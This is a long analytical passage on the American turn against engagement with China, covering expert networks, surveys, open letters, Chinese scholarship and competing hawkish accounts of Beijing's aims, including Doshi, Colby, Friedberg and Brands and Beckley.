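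The dates fit this explanation only partly. The National Security Strategy came out before China abolished presidential term limits, before the Hong Kong law, and before most Americans had heard of the camps in Xinjiang. In February 2018, a few weeks before the term limits ended, Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both served under Obama, argued in "The China Reckoning" in *Foreign Affairs* that American policymakers had got China wrong. The later events therefore cannot have started the turn, as the islands and the industrial plan could have, but they help to explain why so few people wanted to reverse it.

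A structural theorist would point to a longer process. China overtook Japan as the world's second-largest economy in 2010, and soon afterwards Obama announced a "pivot" of American attention and forces to Asia. By the time Trump took office, Democrats were calling for a "pivot 2.0" with more pressure on Beijing, according to The Asan Forum's *The Debate over US Policy toward China Heats Up*. American businesses had also grown unhappy with Chinese trade practices. A harder policy was therefore probably coming under any president, though it is less clear that it had to include a declaration that forty years of policy had failed.

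Nearly everyone accepts that China grew richer without growing freer, but that doesn't settle whether the United States would have been better off without engagement. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, argued in June 2019 that early containment might have produced a China ruled by the same ruthless party but far more militarised and hostile. Ali Wyne, discussing Johnston's essay for RAND, adds that containment would have wrecked American efforts to exploit the split between Beijing and Moscow. He also doubts that it could have worked for long, because China had 979 million people by the end of the 1970s and other countries wanted to sell to them. This is a fair challenge to Mearsheimer's view that Washington could have slowed China's rise, at least on its own.

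### McCourt's rival explanation

David McCourt, a sociologist at the University of California, Davis, thinks the usual account leaves out a step, because events in China affect American policy only after someone in America has interpreted them. He also thinks experts seldom change their minds about their life's work. In *Knowing the PRC* he argues that a proper explanation would identify who changed their view, when, and in response to what. His own explanation is that one group of experts replaced another. He bases this on interviews with 135 China experts in the United States, including officials, diplomats, academics, think-tank staff and journalists, and 32 more in Australia and Britain.

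According to McCourt, Trump's election brought in people from outside the established circle of China specialists. Michael Flynn, Trump's first national security adviser, hired Pottinger, a former marine and former reporter in Beijing. Flynn soon left, but Pottinger stayed, gathered deputies who shared his sense of urgency, and turned their view into official strategy. He and his deputies presented engagement as one continuous policy that had promised to change China and had failed.

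McCourt thinks this worked politically but was poor history. Nixon opened relations with Beijing mainly to put pressure on the Soviet Union. A retired State Department official told McCourt that the word "engagement" became common only under George H.W. Bush, who needed a new reason to keep close ties with China after the Tiananmen killings and the fading of the Soviet threat. Stapleton Roy, a former ambassador to Beijing, says there was never an engagement strategy with uniform contents and goals, so it makes no sense to say "it" failed.

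Once the old policy had a name, engagement, people could take sides on it. In The China Project's *The sociology of ‘China-watching,’ beyond the dove/hawk divide*, McCourt recalled that the language of engagement was only starting to appear when he began his interviews. After Campbell and Ratner's article, engagement became the main issue dividing experts. McCourt now sorts them into four groups.

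| Group | What members tend to think | Where they tend to work | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Competitors | Engagement failed, and China has chosen a long contest with the United States | Security posts in government and think tanks | Matt Pottinger, Kurt Campbell, Rush Doshi |
| Engagers | Engagement was prudent diplomacy and still serves American interests | Senior or retired diplomats, exchange organisations, universities | Stapleton Roy, Susan Shirk, Michael Swaine |
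| Competitive Coexisters | Competition is real, but "strategic competition" is a vague slogan that risks escalation | Early and mid-career posts that involve regular contact with Chinese people | Oriana Skylar Mastro, Samm Sacks, Robert Daly |
| New Cold Warriors | China is a rival or an enemy in a global struggle | Defence and human rights groups, circles close to Congress | Peter Navarro, Steve Bannon, James Fanell |

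McCourt explains these beliefs partly by people's positions. Many Engagers have spent their lives on diplomacy and exchanges with China, so they find it hard to accept that the work failed. The Strategic Competitors have mostly made their careers in security policy in Washington and have less to lose in China. The New Cold Warriors can use harsher language because few of them have to run policy from day to day. The groups also disagree about Taiwan. Engagers especially want to keep "strategic ambiguity", the practice of not saying whether America would fight for the island, while Strategic Competitors and New Cold Warriors want a clearer commitment.

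Explaining why someone holds a belief does not show that it is false. Chinese missiles exist even if a defence analyst pays attention to them because it is their job.

### What the interviews can and cannot prove

The interviews are good evidence of who held which view and how experts saw one another. McCourt asked questions such as whether people would rather have dinner with a strong engager or a fire-breathing hawk, instead of giving them a label to accept or reject. He calls the four groups "ideal types", or deliberate simplifications, and some people fit them badly. He lists the lawyer Jerome Cohen among long-standing experts who had become sceptical of China and of engagement, yet Cohen signed a public letter in 2019 against treating China as an enemy.

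The interviews are weaker evidence about causes. McCourt conducted them between 2018 and 2022, when the National Security Strategy was already in force and everyone knew which side had won. In *Understanding Paradigm Shifts in US Foreign Policy* (Russia Matters, 2025), a review of McCourt's later book on China and Russia experts, Peter Rutland warns that anonymous sources may exaggerate and that readers cannot check them. One such source disparaged the Russian of a former ambassador to Moscow, who in fact speaks it fluently. People who advise governments may also be inclined to believe that advice matters, and Messingschlager, another reviewer, thinks that relying on interviews may lead McCourt to overestimate the influence of experts and underplay structural factors.

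Experts who changed their minds are harder for McCourt to explain. Campbell had been an engager, and McCourt names several other veterans who converted. If China's conduct drove the turn, we would expect many such conversions. McCourt grants that the usual story is "not entirely inaccurate" for this reason, but he thinks most experts abandon their old positions once a new view takes hold, to keep their standing. Either account could explain Campbell and Ratner. They had no prospect of jobs under Trump when they wrote, which suggests conviction, but both returned to government under Biden, who kept the new approach.

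McCourt's best attempt at a test is his comparison with Russia. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, a graver act than anything China had done by then, but American policy towards Russia slid gradually into stalemate rather than reversing sharply. He attributes the difference to the Russia experts, who were fewer and less divided than the China experts. But realists would also expect a milder response to Russia, because its economy was far smaller than China's and was not catching up with America's. The comparison shows that bad conduct alone does not reverse policy, but it leaves open whether the experts made the difference.

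McCourt's evidence therefore supports the fairly limited claim that Pottinger and his colleagues probably affected when the turn came and how sharply Washington broke with its past. Biden's officials had strong partisan reasons to discard Trump's policies but kept this one, which suggests that pressure for some kind of turn went well beyond one team.

### The letters of July 2019

On 3 July 2019 the engagers and their allies objected in an open letter to Trump and Congress, The Washington Post's *China is not an enemy* (2019). Its five authors included Roy, Swaine and Susan Thornton, who had been acting head of the State Department's East Asia bureau under Trump. Another 95 people signed at first, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations later counted more than 200 signatories.

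The signatories said that Beijing's recent behaviour required a firm response, but they denied that China was an economic enemy or an existential threat. They thought Beijing wanted to weaken democratic norms in the world while keeping the economic order from which it had profited, and that it was not clear whether it wanted to replace the United States as global leader. They also said America could not significantly slow China's rise without damaging itself. Robert Jervis was a signatory, and the group's military advice follows his reasoning about the security dilemma. They wanted weapons suited to blocking an attack on American or allied territory and opposed an arms race in weapons for striking deep inside China.

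They also wrote that many Chinese officials knew a moderate and cooperative approach to the West served China's interests, and predicted that American hostility would weaken these officials and strengthen the nationalists.

The hawks answered on 18 July with an open letter in the *Journal of Political Risk*. James Fanell, a retired navy captain who had directed intelligence for the US Pacific Fleet, wrote it, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Open Letter to President Trump Urges Him to Stay the Course*. About a hundred people signed. They told Trump that four decades of engagement had helped to erode American security, and that Americans regard politics as normal and war as the exception, while the People's Republic takes the opposite view (reprinted in Taipei Times, 2019). Giarra (2019), in *Xi Killed Convergence*, wrote that the hawks' opponents feared that calling China an enemy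 would make it one, while the hawks thought that relations had already reached that point.

Much depends on whether Beijing had moderates whom Washington could help. The Asan Forum reports that ordinary hawks doubted any powerful group of reformers existed but thought firm pressure might still change Xi's calculations. The "superhawks" saw a united leadership that would take any American restraint as weakness and push further. The open letter named no moderate officials, and naming them would almost certainly have harmed them. This makes the prediction nearly impossible to check from outside. If nationalists gain ground after American tariffs, doves can blame the tariffs, and hawks can say the nationalists were in charge all along.

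An (2019) writes in *US Experts’ Open Letter Fails to Eliminate Short-term Worries* that the letter spread quickly in China, but that the media there published only excerpts because the signatories had criticised Beijing so harshly. Chinese readers who relied on those excerpts saw only part of what the American doves thought.

### Whether experts feel pressed to sound hawkish

A new view can stay dominant because people find it convincing or because they think it is unsafe to disagree. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) tried to measure the second. Between August and October 2023 they emailed survey invitations to 7,841 people at 102 American think tanks and similar organisations, and 495 (6.3 percent) completed the survey. They also interviewed 55 foreign policy professionals.

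The answers do not look like a consensus. After weighting for party affiliation in the Washington area, about 93 percent of respondents rejected the idea that the president should declare a new cold war. Only 28 percent agreed that engagement had been a failure, while 43 percent disagreed. Respondents also split on whether there would be peace between the two countries if China were a democracy, the question that separates Mearsheimer from hawks who blame the regime. On that question, 37 percent agreed, 30 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral. A 2020 survey by Kertzer, Monten and Tama (2021) had already found that the parties differed significantly over how great a threat China posed.

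Even so, 108 respondents, or 21.8 percent, said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy. Of the 75 who gave details, 60 described pressure to be more hawkish. About 34 percent of the least confrontational quarter of the sample reported such pressure, compared with 16 percent of the most confrontational quarter. One respondent recalled that superiors wanted a paper reworded to make China look more threatening than its author believed it was. Direct censorship was rare, but people more often framed their proposals in terms of threat because they expected them to be better received, a practice one interviewee called "hawkflation".

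Cerny and Truex also ran an experiment in which they told a random half of the respondents that the survey was anonymous and asked the other half to give their names. If people were hiding milder views, those who gave their names should have sounded more hawkish. The two groups differed little overall, but among respondents who had reported pressure, those who gave their names were more hawkish on several questions, by a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale.

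That result is suggestive, but Cerny and Truex had not planned this comparison, and it rests on only about a hundred people. The 21.8 percent figure is also uncertain, because the question covered colleagues as well as the respondents themselves, and people with a grievance may have been more eager to reply. But some people with warmer views of China dropped out when asked for their names, which would hide part of the effect. Giving a name to outside researchers is also a much weaker test of courage than contradicting an employer. Because the survey took place years after the turn, it cannot show that fear of disagreeing caused the turn.

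The study does suggest one way the turn could last. In China Focus' *Under Pressure*, a summary of the study, Cerny and Truex propose that there is some "pluralistic ignorance" in Washington, where people overestimate how many of their colleagues favour confrontation. An official who privately wants a milder policy may then keep quiet, which reinforces that impression in others.

### Why Chinese scholars expected competition

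Minghao Zhao of Fudan University in Shanghai reviewed what Chinese scholars and policy experts had published on the subject and found that most also thought competition with the United States was inevitable, because China was closing the gap in power and Washington was determined to keep its primacy. They often call this a "structural contradiction", a term Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University uses for the relation between any dominant power and a rising one. Wang Jisi of Peking University put more weight on American psychology. He argued in 2010 that competition was unavoidable because Americans would not accept their decline relative to China.

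The Chinese debate began before the Trump administration, after the 2008 financial crisis, which many Chinese analysts saw as a turning point. In 2010 Yuan Peng, then at a leading Beijing institute, wrote that the relationship was changing from one between a superpower and a major power into one between "No. 1" and "No. 2", and warned of a possible new cold war. This history counts against explanations that trace the start of the rivalry to a change of staff in Washington.

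The agreement between the two capitals is limited evidence for the structural view, because observers on the two sides did not reach their conclusion independently. Zhao notes that Chinese authors frequently quote Mearsheimer and like to apply power transition theory, so part of the agreement comes from reading the same books. Zhao also did not count opinions, and scholars in China cannot publish everything they think.

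Other Chinese scholars gave explanations closer to McCourt's. Liu Feng of Nankai University thought Washington overestimated China's capabilities and overreacted because it had lost confidence. Some blamed ideology, and the retired ambassador Ma Zhengang complained of an American "Cold War mentality". Others pointed to clashing policies, such as Obama's pivot to Asia and China's more active regional diplomacy.

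Many Chinese analysts believed Trump's trade war was really about technology. The economist Zhang Yuyan argued that the United States aimed to keep China from becoming an advanced manufacturing power. He called this "confinement" because he thought Cold War-style containment could not work against such a large trading nation.

Few of them thought war was equally certain. Yan expected economic competition and an arms race if the two governments kept ideology out of the rivalry, and proxy wars if they did not. Shi Yinhong of Renmin University would not rule out armed conflict, while Ma thought it practically impossible. More recent Chinese opinion also seems mixed. The 2024 Tsinghua survey showed suspicion, but Xi made a hopeful remark about the Thucydides Trap in September 2026.

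### How matching expectations keep a rivalry going

A small calculation based on Jervis's ranking of outcomes shows how much expectations matter. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, competing while the other holds back 3, mutual competition 2, and holding back alone 0. The numbers are only illustrative. If a government thinks the other will show restraint with probability *p*, then

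value of restraint = 4*p*

value of competing = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is the better choice only if *p*, the chance that the other government will hold back, is above two-thirds. Two governments that each put that chance at 80 percent will both hold back, but with the same power and preferences they will both compete if each puts it at 50 percent. In either case, each government finds that it guessed right, so it has no reason to revise its guess.

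Something like this may have happened with technology. Washington acted against the Chinese telecommunications firms ZTE and Huawei partly because it expected a long contest. In response, Samm Sacks and Lorand Laskai warned, as Wyne reports, that blacklisting such firms might make China more self-reliant and reduce America's influence over it. A Chinese analyst who believed in "confinement" would have seen the measures as confirmation. A Chinese drive for self-reliance looks to an American hawk like preparation for conflict, but a government that only wanted to be safe from further restrictions would do much the same thing.

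Laws can then outlast the expectations behind them. McCourt worries that Congress will write hostility towards China into laws that later presidents cannot easily undo. He cites the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which restricted trade with the Soviet Union and other communist states because they limited emigration. It still applied to Russia two decades after the Soviet Union dissolved.

The calculation also shows that reassurance would fail if one government valued an advantage over a restrained rival at 5 instead of 3, because competing would then be its better choice at every value of *p*. The signatories of the *Washington Post* letter assumed that Beijing placed the lower value on such an advantage, and Fanell's side assumed that it placed the higher one.

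## What different hawks say Beijing wants

James Fanell's letter treated Beijing's hostility as settled. Other hawks tried to explain it, and the main accounts came out between 2015 and 2022. The writers disagree about how far Beijing's aims reach, what drives them, whether anything could change them and how soon Beijing will act. Most of them have served in government, some after publishing, so their disagreements bear on policy.

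### A patient plan to take first place

Michael Pillsbury had watched China for four decades, with ties to the Pentagon and the CIA, when he published his bestseller *The Hundred-Year Marathon* in 2015. The book describes a secret Chinese strategy to replace the United States as the dominant power by 2049, the hundredth anniversary of the People's Republic. As the Christian Science Monitor's *'The Hundred-Year Marathon' outlines a long-term Chinese strategy to replace the US* describes the strategy, China acquires Western technology, builds a powerful economy and finally takes America's place, perhaps without firing a shot. It moves in small steps so that Americans notice too late. *China's secret plan to topple the US as the world's superpower*, a review on Pillsbury's own website, calls the book a mea culpa because he had long urged Washington to help China with money and technology.

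Pillsbury relies on interviews with Chinese defectors, declassified documents and his own career. Wendell Minnick's review for Defense News (2015) describes the book as a mixture of memoir, analysis and history. Its claims are hard to check, since readers cannot question the defectors. Rush Doshi, who also believes that China wants to displace the United States, calls the claim of a secret plan since 1949 somewhat overstated and complains that Pillsbury relies on personal authority and anecdote in key places. The early history also fits poorly with such a plan, because Mao's Great Leap Forward and Cultural Revolution wrecked the country.

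Pillsbury could answer that a goal can survive terrible policies, but that would reduce the "plan" to little more than a wish to be first, which would hardly be secret. Lee Kuan Yew, the founder of modern Singapore, replied "Of course. Why not?" when an interviewer asked him whether China's leaders were serious about becoming number one in Asia and the world.

Doshi (2021), in *The long game*, tried to make the case with better evidence. He collected memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior party officials from libraries, Chinese shopping sites, and bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The party ranks its statements, with a "line" above a "guideline" and a guideline above a "policy", and Doshi tracks how the authoritative phrases change. Before he calls something a grand strategy, he wants evidence that the idea appears in authoritative texts, that institutions can coordinate it, and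 that conduct matches it.

In Doshi's theory, a dominant power controls other states through force, inducements and legitimacy. A rising state first weakens the dominant power's control over it, which Doshi calls blunting. It then builds control over its own neighbours before expanding across the world. He thinks China changed strategy each time its leaders changed their view of American power.

| Strategy | Period | What prompted it | Examples |
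|---|---|---|---|
| Blunting | 1989–2008 | The Tiananmen killings, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse | Sea mines, submarines and anti-ship missiles; joining Asian organisations in order to stall them |
| Building | 2008–2016 | The global financial crisis | Aircraft carriers; the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank; the Belt and Road programme of foreign construction |
| Expansion | Since about 2017 | Brexit, Trump's election and the West's poor response to Covid-19 | Seeking leadership of international bodies; a military with bases around the world; a push to lead in AI and quantum computing |

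If the last strategy succeeded by 2049, China would have replaced the United States as the world's leading state and would rule Taiwan, and American troops might have left Japan and South Korea. Doshi attributes these aims to a long-standing party consensus rather than to Xi's personality, so a new leader would probably make little difference.

China's aircraft carriers are an example of the method. For years Beijing put off acquiring them because they were expensive and the Americans could easily sink them. After 2008 it went ahead, and in the same period the party revised its advice to "hide capabilities and bide time" into a call to "actively accomplish something". The two changes together are better evidence than either would be alone. But China's economy had also grown several times over since the early 1990s, and a much richer country with more trade at sea would probably have wanted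 carriers anyway.

Blunting raises a harder problem for Doshi, because a frightened government would do it too. By his own account, it began when Beijing came to see the United States as its main threat. The scholar Michael Swaine, whom Doshi quotes as a sceptic, wrote in 2018 that no conclusive evidence showed China trying to eject the United States from Asia. Doshi replies that the global aims are visible in Xi's speeches. But a later study by David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, which Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* reprints in part, used party texts to argue that China is a status quo power.

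Doshi became deputy senior director for China and Taiwan in the Biden administration. He argues that Beijing's aims stay fixed, but that it becomes bolder when the United States looks weak and more careful when it looks strong, which offers some practical guidance to an official in such a post.

### A power that may have peaked

One expectation is that a patient China would be most dangerous around the middle of the century, when it had caught up. Responsible Statecraft (2022) contrasts this with the argument of *Danger Zone*, a 2022 book by Hal Brands, a professor of global affairs, and the political scientist Michael Beckley. Brands and Beckley (2021) had previewed that argument in *China Is a Declining Power*. They argue that a country whose position keeps improving should put off a showdown until it is stronger. A dissatisfied country that has risen for a long time and then expects to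 fall is more dangerous, because it may grab what it can while it still has the means.

Their main cases are Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. Germany had overtaken Britain in iron and steel, but Russia was adding 470,000 men to its army and France was enlarging its own. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, wanted to fight "while we still stand a chance of victory". Japan's economic growth fell from 6.1 percent a year between 1904 and 1919 to 1.8 percent in the 1920s, and then the Depression closed its export markets. It took Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. By 1941 the United States was building a force that Japan could not match, and Japan attacked first.

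Brands and Beckley think China is entering the same position. They expect it to lose 200 million working-age adults between 2020 and 2050 and to gain 200 million old people. China's official growth rate fell from 14 percent in 2007 to 6 percent in 2019, and they cite studies that put the true rate nearer 2 percent. Its total debt grew eightfold between 2008 and 2019. Japan, Australia, India and others were arming or forming closer ties against Beijing. In 2021 they wrote that China would be "sorely tempted" to use force against Taiwan within a decade, and that its best chance would come in the late 2020s, when the Pentagon would be retiring old ships and aircraft. They did not expect China to rampage across Asia as Japan once did.

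Their other cases ended in very different ways. France sent 14,000 troops to former colonies in Africa after its postwar boom ended in the 1970s. The United States built a navy and took colonies in the 1890s. If sending troops to Africa and starting a world war both count as acting boldly, the theory is little help in predicting how far Beijing would go. The essay also leaves out Japan and the Soviet Union. Japan stayed peaceful through decades of slow growth after its boom ended around 1990. The Soviet economy slowed badly from the 1970s, and Moscow eventually gave up its empire in Europe without a fight. Brands and Beckley could fairly answer that Japan was a democracy under American protection, and that the Soviet Union did invade Afghanistan in 1979. Both answers would make the regime and its aims at least as important as the slowdown.

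Brands and Beckley's argument also doesn't explain why Beijing would attack at all. Suppose Beijing thinks it would have a 50 percent chance of taking Taiwan today and a 30 percent chance in ten years. That is a reason to attack now rather than later, but a government that finds the present situation bearable might well prefer never to run a 50 percent risk of disaster. Their argument works only if Beijing regards the loss of Taiwan as nearly intolerable, which is a claim about intentions that Chinese population figures cannot support.

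It is also unclear whether China's leaders think their country is in decline. In January 2021, a few months before the essay appeared, Xi said that "time and momentum are on our side", and Doshi uses the remark as evidence for the opposite thesis. But leaders seldom announce that their country has peaked, and Moltke would not have voiced his pessimism in a public speech. By December 2026, a little over half of the decade had passed without an invasion, which is only mild evidence against a forecast centred on the late 2020s.

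In *China Has Two Paths To Global Domination* (2020), Jake Sullivan, who later became Biden's national security adviser, and Brands wrote that China might gradually fill a gap left by the United States. They noted that they had started with different views on whether stable relations were still possible. Brands's later work with Beckley still attributed large ambitions to China but changed the timetable. Beckley has continued to argue that a stagnant China might be more explosive, though he is more cautious than he was in *Danger Zone*, according to a commentary listed by Tufts University.

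### Dominance in Asia, whatever Beijing intends

Elbridge Colby helped write the Pentagon's 2018 defence strategy and published *The Strategy of Denial* in 2021. In an interview for Carnegie Council's *The Strategy of Denial* (2022), he advised looking at power and "not intent at some particular time", because intentions change. He compared this to the American constitution, which is built on the idea that nobody should be trusted with too much power. Colby expected China to produce 20 to 25 percent of the world's output and Asia about half. Since China makes up about half of Asia's economy, its neighbours cannot balance its power without American help.

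So far this is close to Mearsheimer's theory, but Colby also has a view of what Beijing wants. He thinks it is pursuing "something like regional hegemony and possibly more". In his 2019 testimony to a congressional commission, CNAS's *The Implications of China Developing a World-Class Military*, he said this need not involve conquest, since China has little use for more land. Its neighbours would keep their own governments but clear important military, economic and diplomatic decisions with Beijing. China would then set up a trading system that favoured its own firms. In *The Morality of a Strategy of Denial* (2022), he argues that a state with that much power could control the American economy and so threaten Americans' liberties.

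Colby testified that China had good reason to wait, because its prospects looked better with every year of growth. In his account, though, the United States, Japan, India and Australia could combine against it, so Beijing would want to pick off members of that coalition one at a time, through a short war that frightened the rest. Colby's book names Taiwan as the first target and the Philippines as the natural next one, in a passage that Pekingnology reprints.

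Paul Heer, the senior American intelligence officer for East Asia from 2007 to 2015, attacked Colby's argument. In *Should America Try to Pacify Chinese Hegemony?*, published in The National Interest, he wrote that Colby looks at the forces Beijing would need for conquest and infers that it intends to use them. In Heer's view, Colby also assumes that a Chinese-led Asia would shut Americans out, although China depends on trade with them. Heer added that Colby ignores the security dilemma, since a coalition built to contain China would give Beijing another reason to arm.

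Colby anticipated part of this in his book, where he grants that a dominant China might treat the United States generously but thinks that it "might very well not". He also thinks Beijing has every incentive to hide its ambitions. Heer answers that Beijing has that incentive only if it has such ambitions. Colby is in effect arguing for insurance, which can make sense without certainty about Beijing's ambitions. But unlike most insurance, his policy might make the danger it guards against more likely. Whether it does depends partly on how Beijing reads American intentions, and Colby wanted to avoid that kind of question about intentions.

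Colby holds that China must dominate Asia before it can lead the world. Sullivan and Brands suggest that it might instead bypass the American position in the Pacific by building influence across Eurasia, leading in AI and other technologies, and shaping international rules. If so, the United States could successfully defend Taiwan and still lose global leadership to China.

Colby returned to the Pentagon in Trump's second term as its chief policy official. In *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, a speech to military officers in May 2026, Colby (2026) again put denial first, arguing that American forces should stop an enemy from seizing and holding an ally's key territory but should not try to conquer or subjugate a nuclear power. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy also contains reassurances for Beijing. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*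 quotes the strategy's statement that the aim is not to dominate, strangle or humiliate China and does not require regime change.

On 1 December 2026 Colby repeated in Washington that "we are not pursuing the strangulation of China", while insisting on a favourable balance of power in the region. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes his approach as more measured than before. The change seems to be mostly in tone. Colby had already promised Beijing an honoured place in a balanced Asia in his book, and he has good reason to soften his language while his president is courting Xi.

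### A party that cannot feel safe

Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton political scientist who had worked for Vice President Dick Cheney and who wrote *Getting China Wrong* (2022), puts as much weight on the regime as Colby puts on power. In CFR's *Miscalculating on China, With Aaron L. Friedberg*, he says that the party's determination to keep its monopoly on power explains "if not everything, a good deal" of what China does.

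Chinese leaders wanted the wealth that markets bring without the political change that might follow. Deng Xiaoping said that an open window lets in fresh air but also flies, by which he meant liberal ideas. His colleague Chen Yun compared the market to a bird that the party must keep in a cage. Party leaders also feared "peaceful evolution". John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had used that phrase in the 1950s for the hope that Western ideas would loosen communist rule in eastern Europe. After the Tiananmen killings in 1989, the party purged those who had come closest to favouring political reform. It has also studied the Soviet collapse intensively.

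On this account, China's rulers feel threatened by the example of successful democracies and by American warships. They therefore want to lead Asia and eventually surpass the United States in wealth, technology and influence, partly to weaken liberal ideas. The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, also by Heer, quotes Friedberg's conclusion that the nature of the regime leaves "little prospect of a stable and mutually satisfactory accommodation". Scobell and He also think Beijing acts out of fear for the regime. They infer that calming this fear would help, while Friedberg thinks Washington could calm it only by making concessions it should not make.

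These hawks disagree about which part of the regime matters most. According to a review in Law & Liberty, Friedberg worries less about the party's communist roots than about its Leninist structure, a disciplined organisation that allows no rival centre of power. Miles Yu gives more weight to the Marxist belief that capitalism must fall. The disagreement affects how to judge reform, because a party could drop Marx's economics and remain Leninist.

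Matt Pottinger wrote the best-known policy essay in this vein with Mike Gallagher, a Republican who had chaired the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party. *No Substitute for Victory* (2024) accuses China's leaders of a "malevolent strategy" and criticises Biden for merely managing the competition. Doshi, who had by then left the White House, wrote a critique. In *Pottinger and Gallagher Reply*, they answered that his assessment of the threat had much in common with theirs, but they thought the danger had grown into "something much scarier" because the party was underwriting proxy wars in several regions. The quarrel was mainly over policy, which shows that hawks can broadly agree on what Beijing wants but disagree on what to do about it.

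One of Heer's two main complaints is that Friedberg is vague about how far Beijing's aims reach. Friedberg variously says that Beijing wants to displace the United States as the leading global power, to match it and later surpass it, or to dominate "at least" a larger sphere of influence. The statements by Xi that Friedberg quotes describe China as *a* global leader, not the only one. Heer's other complaint is that Friedberg treats Beijing's suspicion as a product of the regime, even though American officials are just as quick to see hostile intent. If both governments think that way, the cause may lie in their relationship.

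Friedberg has a reasonable answer to the second complaint. The party feared peaceful evolution throughout the decades when Washington was helping China to grow, so American hostility cannot be the whole cause. But he concedes that the party's leaders "weren't entirely wrong", because American presidents said openly that trade would change China. The history therefore doesn't show how the party would treat a United States that had convincingly given up hope of transforming it. The Pentagon's 2026 statement on regime change is a small step towards finding out, though Beijing knows that the next president could withdraw it.

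Vietnam is a problem for the strict version of the account. A Leninist party rules there too, yet Colby told Carnegie Council that he would gladly have the country in a coalition against China. Friedberg could correctly reply that Vietnam is too weak to remake Asia. But then the regime produces a lasting conflict only when the country is also very powerful, so this account needs part of Colby's.

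### An adversary in trade

Robert Lighthizer, the trade representative in Trump's first term, and Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser in both, focus on American manufacturing. They argue that Beijing uses subsidies, closed markets, and forced transfer or theft of technology to move industry to China, and that the export earnings then pay for its technological and military rise. Navarro and Greg Autry made a lurid version of the case in *Death by China* (2011). Lighthizer told CBS in February 2025 that China was "an existential threat" and wanted to be number one in the world, according to Pekingnology.

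The practices are mostly well documented, and Beijing has announced some of the goals in its industrial plans. This evidence is less clear about Beijing's wider intentions. Japan and South Korea also grew rich with trade barriers and heavy state support, and neither was trying to bring down the United States. A country that depends on exports also needs foreign customers who can afford to buy them.

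Many economists would add that a trade deficit is a poor measure of harm, because it depends largely on how much each country saves and spends, and because buyers gain from cheap goods. Lighthizer's side can reply that a country that no longer makes its own chips or medicines is vulnerable however cheaply it buys them. This is a good argument about goods like those, but a much weaker one about toys and furniture.

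Economic hawks also disagree about whether pressure can change China's behaviour. Sitaraman warns that leverage shrinks as China replaces foreign technology with its own. A partial test is the deal Lighthizer concluded in January 2020, in which Beijing promised to buy an extra 200 billion dollars of American goods and services over two years. China's purchases fell far short, but the pandemic spread within weeks of the signing, so the shortfall is weak evidence that Beijing never meant to comply.

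### Where the accounts contradict each other

| Account | How far the aims reach | What drives them | How fast | Could they change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient plan (Pillsbury, Doshi) | Asia first, then first place in the world by 2049 | National restoration under the party | Over decades; Doshi expects faster moves when America looks weak | The methods could, but hardly the aims |
| Peaking power (Brands and Beckley) | Taiwan and nearby seas, primacy in Asia, a challenge for world leadership | Ambition, made urgent by fear of decline | Boldest in the 2020s | Deterrence could delay action until China is weaker |
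| Regional hegemony (Colby) | Dominance in Asia, probably followed by global pre-eminence | Power and opportunity | Patient, with a short war if the coalition looks breakable | Yes, for better or worse, so policy should not depend on them |
| Leninist regime (Friedberg, Pottinger, Gallagher, Yu) | Dominance in Asia and a worldwide challenge to liberal ideas | The party's fear for its rule, and ideology | A long struggle | Probably only with the regime |
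| Economic adversary (Lighthizer, Navarro) | First place in industry and technology | Wealth as a source of power | Already under way | Economic hawks disagree |

Some of these accounts are compatible. Doshi and Friedberg both describe a Leninist party and think its aims are older than Xi, and one could accept most of both books.

Doshi's view of China's timing contradicts Brands and Beckley's. He thinks China becomes careful when its relative position worsens, while they think it becomes reckless. Colby's 2019 testimony also conflicts with *Danger Zone*, because he saw a China with a bright future and good reason to wait. The choice between these views affects budgets, since money spent on missiles that Taiwan can use by 2028 can't be spent on research that produces results in 2045.

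Friedberg and Colby disagree about whether the problem is permanent. Friedberg sees the regime as the cause, so a liberal China could be a partner even if it were very powerful. Colby would still want a coalition to balance it, because a liberal government might not last and China's power would remain. Lighthizer's concern differs from both of theirs, and democracy might not resolve it, since a democratic China could go on subsidising its steel.

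### One chip policy, five explanations

These accounts are flexible enough to fit China's drive to make its own advanced chips. Beijing set its target for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, several years before the main American chip controls. The controls therefore cannot have started the drive, though they very likely strengthened it.

Pillsbury would see the drive as the marathon's first stage, in which China acquires Western technology and learns to do without the West. Doshi traces the motive to 1989, when American sanctions after Tiananmen exposed how much China depended on the United States for technology, capital and customers. Domestic chips would reduce that dependence, and would now also help China lead what Xi calls a new industrial revolution. Brands and Beckley would stress that Beijing has to secure key technologies soon, as rich countries close their markets and laboratories,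 and that it could use its control of those technologies to coerce other states.

Colby's account suggests that Beijing wants its own chips in case of war. He told the congressional commission in 2019 that if China expected a distant blockade, it would adapt its economy and supply lines to withstand one, and domestically made chips would help it do so. Friedberg thinks the party wants China to depend less on foreigners and foreigners to depend more on China, because the party has always treated economic policy as a tool of power. Lighthizer and Navarro see the chip subsidies as an attempt to take over the industry, as China has done with other goods.

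All of these explanations are plausible. If the chip drive is about 90 percent likely under each of them, its existence gives no reason to prefer one over another. It also doesn't show that Beijing is hostile, since self-reliance appeals to a frightened government too. A hawk who cites the chip drive as proof of a particular theory is mostly restating what they already believed.

We would learn more if the drive failed. Suppose that for five years China's best chips fall further behind, the American lead in AI widens, and China's growth slows. On Doshi's account, Beijing should go back to biding its time, as it did after 1989. Brands and Beckley would expect it to take greater risks over Taiwan while its forces still had an advantage there. Colby would care about the chips only so far as they altered the military balance around the island. Friedberg would expect tighter control at home and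 no concession that weakened the party, even in return for chips. On Lighthizer's account, Beijing would probably subsidize older chips and other exports more heavily, and have little desire for a war that would close China's markets.

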